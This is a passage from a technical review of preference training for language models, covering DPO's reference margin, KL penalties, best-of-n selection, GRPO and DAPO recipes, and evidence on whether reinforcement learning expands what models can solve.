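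A less probable rejected response means a higher reference margin, so this result suggests that DPO learns more from pairs that the reference ranks correctly or nearly so. But a high margin isn't enough. Gibberish of the same length should be less probable than any failed program, yet using it as the rejected response helped most of the students little more than extra training on the preferred responses did. Real programs attached to the wrong prompts worked better than gibberish at every model size, whether or not their tokens were shuffled.

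Neither study isolates the effect of the reference margin's sign. Doing so would require two training sets with equally large gaps and equally clear preferences. In one set, the reference model would assign higher probability to the preferred responses, and in the other, to the rejected ones.

### The case for keeping the reference

The reference term corrects for length. DPO compares each response's probability with its own reference probability, so in the running example the long response starts level with the short one, and the model doesn't have to make up for the lower probability caused by the extra tokens.

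Under a loss that used total log-probability without a reference, the same pair would start out wrong by 48 nats, and training would push hard to make long strings probable. Meng and colleagues found that removing length normalisation from SimPO led to longer and worse text. HyPO brings back some of this pressure because it drops the reference term on misranked pairs and doesn't normalise for length. This pressure could explain the jump in raw win rate on Mistral-7B-Instruct.

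Ordinary DPO doesn't fully correct for length. Park and colleagues' version, which adds an explicit length term, scored 17.4% in Meng and colleagues' Mistral-7B tests, about two points above ordinary DPO.

The reference model also keeps the text readable. Liu and colleagues removed it from the DPO loss without adding length normalisation or any other safeguard, and the resulting models did no better than DPO with a well-chosen beta. They prove that minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising reward plus entropy, the objective that produced improbable text in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

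With the best beta, DPO also outperformed ORPO, a reference-free method whose developers had reported better results than DPO's. ORPO and similar methods need a substitute for the reference model, such as extra fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

### Whether better rankings mean better text

The clearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained the same two models at several values of beta. The table shows total ranking accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

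| Beta | Mistral, ranking accuracy | Mistral, win rate | Tulu 2, ranking accuracy | Tulu 2, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 43.5% | 7.6% | 43.9% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 14.0% | 46.2% | 9.4% |
| 0.05 | 51.3% | 13.3% | 48.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 54.4% | 16.1% | 53.6% | 10.5% |
| 0.01 | 60.5% | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 70.4% | 12.4% | 68.0% | Degenerate text |

Ranking accuracy rose with each reduction in beta, while the win rate rose and then fell. At a beta of 0.01, Mistral and Tulu both ranked 60.5% of pairs correctly. Mistral gave its best answers at that setting, but Tulu's were no better than before DPO. At 0.005, Tulu ranked more than two thirds of the pairs correctly but could no longer write usable text. Liu and colleagues found that a smaller beta leads to extreme changes in the probabilities of more tokens, which probably makes the model unstable.

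Chen and colleagues saw the same split within a single training run. They sampled 500 responses from Pythia-2.8B at various points in DPO training and had GPT-4 compare them with the reference model's. At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, as the model's weights moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling then, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting, and the loss alone would not have revealed the drop in win rate.

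They then multiplied the reference margin in the loss by a constant between 0 and 2. A multiplier of 0 removes the reference, and 1 gives ordinary DPO. At 2, the running pair starts with a loss of 0.008, as if the model had already learned it, while a pair with a reference margin of +48 starts with a loss of 4.8. A large multiplier therefore concentrates training on pairs that the reference already ranks correctly, and a small one concentrates it on misranked pairs.

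With multipliers of 1.25 or more, ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together. Among the models whose weights had moved furthest from the reference, higher ranking accuracy came with a lower win rate. Chen and colleagues suspect that increasing the margins too much damages the writing ability a model gained in pretraining. They tested this on one fairly weak model.

HyPO is the best counterexample, because clipping the negative margins improved both ranking accuracy and win rate. But its ranking accuracy was only 60.4%, about the level at which Mistral did best and Tulu had begun to fail. GPT-4 also judged all of these AlpacaEval tests and supplied most of the training labels, so the tests are weak evidence of whether people would prefer the answers.

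Correcting a ranking can do harm. In the earlier example, "You're welcome." has a probability of 1% and 3.5 × 10^22 long answers share 50%. A model can rank one long answer above the short one by making that exact string e^48 times more probable, which amounts to memorising it. To rank all the long answers above the short one, it would have to push the probability of "You're welcome." below about 3 × 10^−23. A model that already writes a long answer 99.998% of the time would gain almost nothing from either change, and the second would stop it from giving the short reply even when it was right.

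The argument is much weaker when the two responses are similar in length, because a negative reference margin then reflects the wording, and correcting it might well improve the text. Applying HyPO only to such pairs could test this, but none of these studies reports doing so.

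## Reinforcement learning and freshly sampled responses

Reinforcement learning can make a preferred kind of answer common only if the model already produces it sometimes. The model samples responses, a reward model or automatic checker scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. An answer the model never samples gets no reward, no matter how much raters would like it or how weak the KL penalty is.

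The dataset's responses affect reinforcement learning only through the reward model, which then scores new responses from the model being trained. So, as with the KL penalty, the rarity of the preferred kind of answer matters, not whether a particular pair is misranked.

### How rare is too rare

If a kind of answer makes up a share s of the model's responses, the chance of seeing it at least once in N samples is 1 − (1 − s)^N. With 16 samples per prompt, a kind of answer that the model gives once in a thousand responses appears for only 1.6% of prompts.

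The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty doesn't account for this difficulty because it covers every possible response, sampled or not. In the earlier calculation, a kind of answer with a probability of 1 in 59,000 could grow to about half of the model's output, but a training run with 16 samples per prompt would sample it only about once every 3,700 prompts.

A model may be able to learn from rare replies if it can apply what it learns from one prompt to others. A run over 100,000 prompts would produce about 27 replies that, for example, ask a clarifying question first, and the model could pick up the habit from those. Longer answers are easier to learn, because the model can lengthen its answers a little at a time and get more reward at each step. The solution to one hard mathematics problem is harder to learn, since success on other problems may not help and a half-correct solution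 usually gets no reward.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training on such problems, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It weights each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one response in 16 is correct, it gets a weight of about 3.9 and each wrong one gets about −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that discards such prompts, along with those where every response is correct.

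Reinforcement learning can also favour a worse answer even after the model has sampled a good one. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses a simple setting in which faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right final answer and so earns the reward. In this setting, training provably settles on the faulty reasoning if the base model gives the correct step too little probability.

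### What best-of-n selection can reach

Best-of-n sampling shows the limits of selection clearly because it needs no training. The reference model writes n responses, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the resulting probability of each response y, assuming that no two responses have the same reward:

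probability of y after selection = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

F(y) is the chance that a fresh response from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The difference between them is y's reference probability. Picking the highest-scoring of n fresh responses returns y with probability F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n. The slope of u^n is at most n for u between 0 and 1, so this selection can make a response at most n times as probable as it was under the reference model. For n = 16, the response's log-probability rises by at most log 16, or about 2.8 nats.

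Low-scoring responses can lose much more than that. When two long responses are each very improbable as exact strings, selection changes the margin between them by about (n − 1) × log(F(A)/F(B)). Suppose the preferred response in the running example outscores everything else the model writes, and the rejected one outscores a quarter of it. Best-of-16 then improves the margin by 15 × log 4, or 21 nats, from −48 to −27, so the pair is still misranked.

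Beirami and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. For n = 16, the bound is 1.84 nats. It is nearly exact when the model almost never writes the same response twice, as with long answers. If there are only two possible answers and they are equally likely, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The selected response beats a fresh reference response at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16.

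The bound doesn't depend on length, so the KL divergence from selecting among 1,000-token answers is at most 1.84 nats, even though each answer is extremely improbable. But the effect of selection does depend on how common the preferred kind of answer is. The table compares best-of-16 with the optimum under a KL penalty at a beta of 0.1 and 75% agreement, assuming that the reward model always scores the preferred kind higher.

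| Preferred kind's share under the reference | Share after best-of-16 | Share at the KL-penalty optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.998% | 99.998% |
| 10% | 81% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 15% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 98% |
| 1 in 59,000 | 0.03% | 50% |

The two methods give similar results for common kinds of answer, but best-of-16 does far worse for rare ones because it can only choose from the answers the model wrote. It also uses only the order of the rewards, so it favours a kind of answer equally strongly whether 51% or 99% of raters prefer it.

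If developers train the model to reproduce the selected responses exactly, then sample and select again, a kind of response that starts at one in 59,000 grows to 0.03%, 0.4%, 7% and then 67% of responses over four rounds. The process is most likely to fail in the first round, when it depends on a handful of examples.

### A controlled test of fresh samples

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tests whether fresh samples matter more when the best responses are improbable. It compares training on fresh responses from the model being trained (on-policy data) with training on older samples or a fixed dataset.

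The first experiment used a toy problem in which each response was ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the exact reward was known. In one version, the reward peaked where the reference model put little probability, and in the other it peaked near the reference model's most probable responses. Fresher samples led to faster learning in both versions, but stale samples did much more harm in the first version.

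They then trained language models with artificial rewards based on length:

- Min Length rewarded the shortest responses, which the reference model rarely wrote.
- Mode Length rewarded responses close to the dataset's average length, which were common.
- Skew Length used the same reward as Min Length, but 95% of the responses in the preference data were cut short, so the data also differed from what the reference model wrote.

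One experiment varied freshness by changing how many responses the model sampled before training on them, from 64 (the freshest) to 256, while keeping the size of each update fixed. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, fresher samples gave faster and better results in Min Length and Skew Length but made little difference in Mode Length. DPO on fresh pairs, which the model sampled and a reward model ranked, also learned faster and reached better results than DPO on fixed pairs in Min Length and Skew Length. In Mode Length, all the methods performed about equally well.

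In these tests, the ideal kind of response is rare under the reference model, but an individual response of that kind can still be more probable than the alternatives. The ideal response in Min Length is an empty one. The reference model almost never stops immediately, but an empty response probably still has a higher total probability than any particular long one. Most pairs in this test would therefore have positive reference margins, the opposite of the running example, yet on-policy sampling still helped. So the share of misranked pairs in a dataset is a poor guide to whether training on it requires fresh samples.

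Fresh samples may help because DPO on fixed pairs doesn't control which responses gain the probability that others lose. When Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, both the preferred and the rejected responses became less probable, so responses outside the dataset gained probability. But with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the preferred responses became more probable. With on-policy sampling, the reward model scores the responses that gain probability and can give the bad ones low scores. However, the reward model was trained on the same fixed pairs, so it may misjudge responses unlike them.

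Fresher samples also raised reward on AlpacaFarm with two other reinforcement learning methods. But a reward model supplied the preference labels there. The experiment also didn't vary where the reward peaked, so the evidence that the peak's position matters comes only from the artificial rewards.

### Mixing fresh and fixed pairs in DPO

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested mixtures of on-policy and existing data on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and used a reward model to sort responses by quality. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs.

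| Preferred responses in the existing data | No on-policy data | 10% on-policy | 20% on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 34.5% | 39.4% | 39.2% |
| Low quality | 25.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |

A small share of on-policy data added nearly five points when the existing preferred responses were good, but less than two when they were poor. Doubling the share brought no further gain. When the preferred responses were good, the on-policy data also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by about two points.

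The quality of the preferred responses mattered more than the mixture. When the rejected responses were the worst available, replacing low-quality preferred responses with the best ones raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred responses were the best available, varying the rejected responses moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%.

Pan and colleagues also tried keeping the preferred responses fixed while the current model wrote the rejected ones. They prove that, for a small beta, this approximates supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses with a weak KL penalty. The method scored 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning, and the two were within half a point of each other on another dataset. It can teach answers that the model would hardly ever write, because the dataset supplies them.

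One of their theorems states that DPO leaves a response's probability unchanged if the response never appears in the data. That can't be literally true of a neural network, where one set of parameters determines the probability of every response, and it doesn't fit the shifts that Tajwar and colleagues measured. It is more plausible that, without examples of a good kind of answer, DPO doesn't directly train the model to favour it, so any improvement depends on how the model generalises.

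Neither the mixture experiment nor the quality experiment measured how probable the preferred responses were under the reference model, so the on-policy gains could come from reaching improbable answers or from showing the model its own typical mistakes. For code, the second explanation looks doubtful, since *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* found that a model's own failures were less useful than those of smaller models.

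### How probable trained models' outputs are under their base models

If reinforcement learning mostly selects from responses a model already produces, the trained model's outputs should be typical under its base model. The available measurements come from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, so they don't reflect human preferences about writing.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, took two problems from AIME 2024, a demanding American school competition. For each problem, they sampled 16 solutions from the base model Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from a version trained with reinforcement learning, then measured the perplexity of every solution under the base model. The trained model's solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the base model's range, so they were among the more typical solutions for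 the base model.

Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is a per-token measure. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) offers a more thorough comparison. The team ran Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with the DAPO recipe on the same text and compared their predictions at every position. At more than 83% of positions, the predictions were almost identical, even though DAPO has no KL penalty. Where they differed, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time.

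The base model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 8% to over 44% when it used the trained model's tokens at the positions where the two models' predictions differed most. This changed an average of 280 tokens per solution, or 7.8% of the tokens.

Small changes like these can still add up to a large difference in total probability. Suppose the base model gave each substituted token a third of the probability of the token it replaced, and the other tokens stayed equally predictable. With 280 substitutions, the solution would lose about 308 nats of log-probability, but in a text of about 3,600 tokens that is less than 0.09 nats per token. A trained model's outputs can therefore look typical by perplexity and still be far less probable as whole strings.

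Supervised fine-tuning changed predictions at many more positions than reinforcement learning did. This is consistent with what each method trains on, since fine-tuning raises the probability of text from other sources, while reinforcement learning uses responses sampled from the model itself.

### Whether training adds new solutions

Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model can't. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 held-out competition problems as GRPO training went on.

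| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled single-attempt accuracy while barely reducing coverage. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by about three more points but lowered coverage by more than four. Yue and colleagues had removed the KL penalty from these runs, so the penalty doesn't explain why the model failed to solve new problems.

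The base model could have reached some correct answers by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for some of the hardest problems the base model solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems on GSM8K and five of six on AIME 2024. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

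*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the lost coverage. Most correct samples come from problems the base model often solves, so these problems dominate training. Learning from them also made the model less likely to write correct solutions to other problems. Nguyen, La and colleagues improved coverage by training only on problems with low success rates.

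Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared models problem by problem, allowing up to 16,384 attempts per problem on some tasks. After reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Chance alone would produce some changes in both directions, but not so many more losses than gains.

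Wu and colleagues also measured how probable solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4 were under the models. Training lowered their log-probability by about 0.22 nats per token on AIME 2024 problems that only the starting model solved, and raised it by about 0.18 on olympiad problems that only the trained model solved.

Other researchers disagree about how firm the limit is. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that gaps between base and trained models often shrink when both get the same number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, usually a progression from easier to harder problems, can take a model beyond its base. This is plausible because learning the easier problems could make solutions to the harder ones less rare. Yue, Nguyen and Wu and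 their colleagues studied models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results don't establish a ceiling for frontier models.

Training a model on solutions from outside sources is a more dependable way to widen the range of problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, or supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the DAPO model solved more in one attempt (41% versus 36%), but the fine-tuned model solved more within 256 attempts (67% versus 55%).

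### Training without a KL penalty

GRPO originally included a KL penalty, but several later recipes for reasoning leave it out. *DAPO* omits it on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may have to move far from its starting point, so the penalty is unnecessary. It also checks final answers with a rule, which avoids the errors of a learned reward model. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows DAPO in dropping the penalty.

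DAPO, which removes the KL penalty, raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 to 50%, compared with 30% for a basic GRPO run. The published breakdown attributes this gain to other changes, such as better handling of overlong answers, and doesn't include a separate test of removing the penalty. Training can therefore work well without the penalty, but these results don't show that removing it helped.

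When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same, but coverage at 128 attempts was much lower than without the penalty, which is meant to preserve the base model's variety. A coefficient this small barely constrains the optimum. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum would still multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^1000. The drop must therefore come from how training proceeded or from chance, and a single comparison isn't enough to determine which. Nguyen and colleagues also found that a KL penalty didn't prevent the loss of coverage.

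Wu and colleagues' main example, ProRL, takes a middle course. It keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference model, much as TR-DPO does.

Even without the penalty, clipping in PPO and GRPO limits how quickly improbable text can become more likely. Clipping stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by a set factor, usually 1.2, since the last round of sampling. This doesn't effectively limit increases for a token already at 90%, but a token at 1% can reach only about 1.2% in one round and needs at least 22 rounds to reach 50%. DAPO raises the factor to 1.28, which reduces that minimum to 16 rounds. The change added two points on AIME 2024.

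The case for dropping the penalty is much weaker when the reward comes from human preferences. A program that checks a mathematical answer stays accurate however strange the solution looks, although it can reward a lucky guess. A learned reward model is more easily fooled, so Tajwar and colleagues keep the penalty in their training objective. None of the studies above removes the penalty while training against a learned preference reward. The closest evidence comes from the earlier experiment by Xiao and colleagues, where replacing the penalty with a reward for entropy produced unreadable text, but that change also pushed the model towards randomness.
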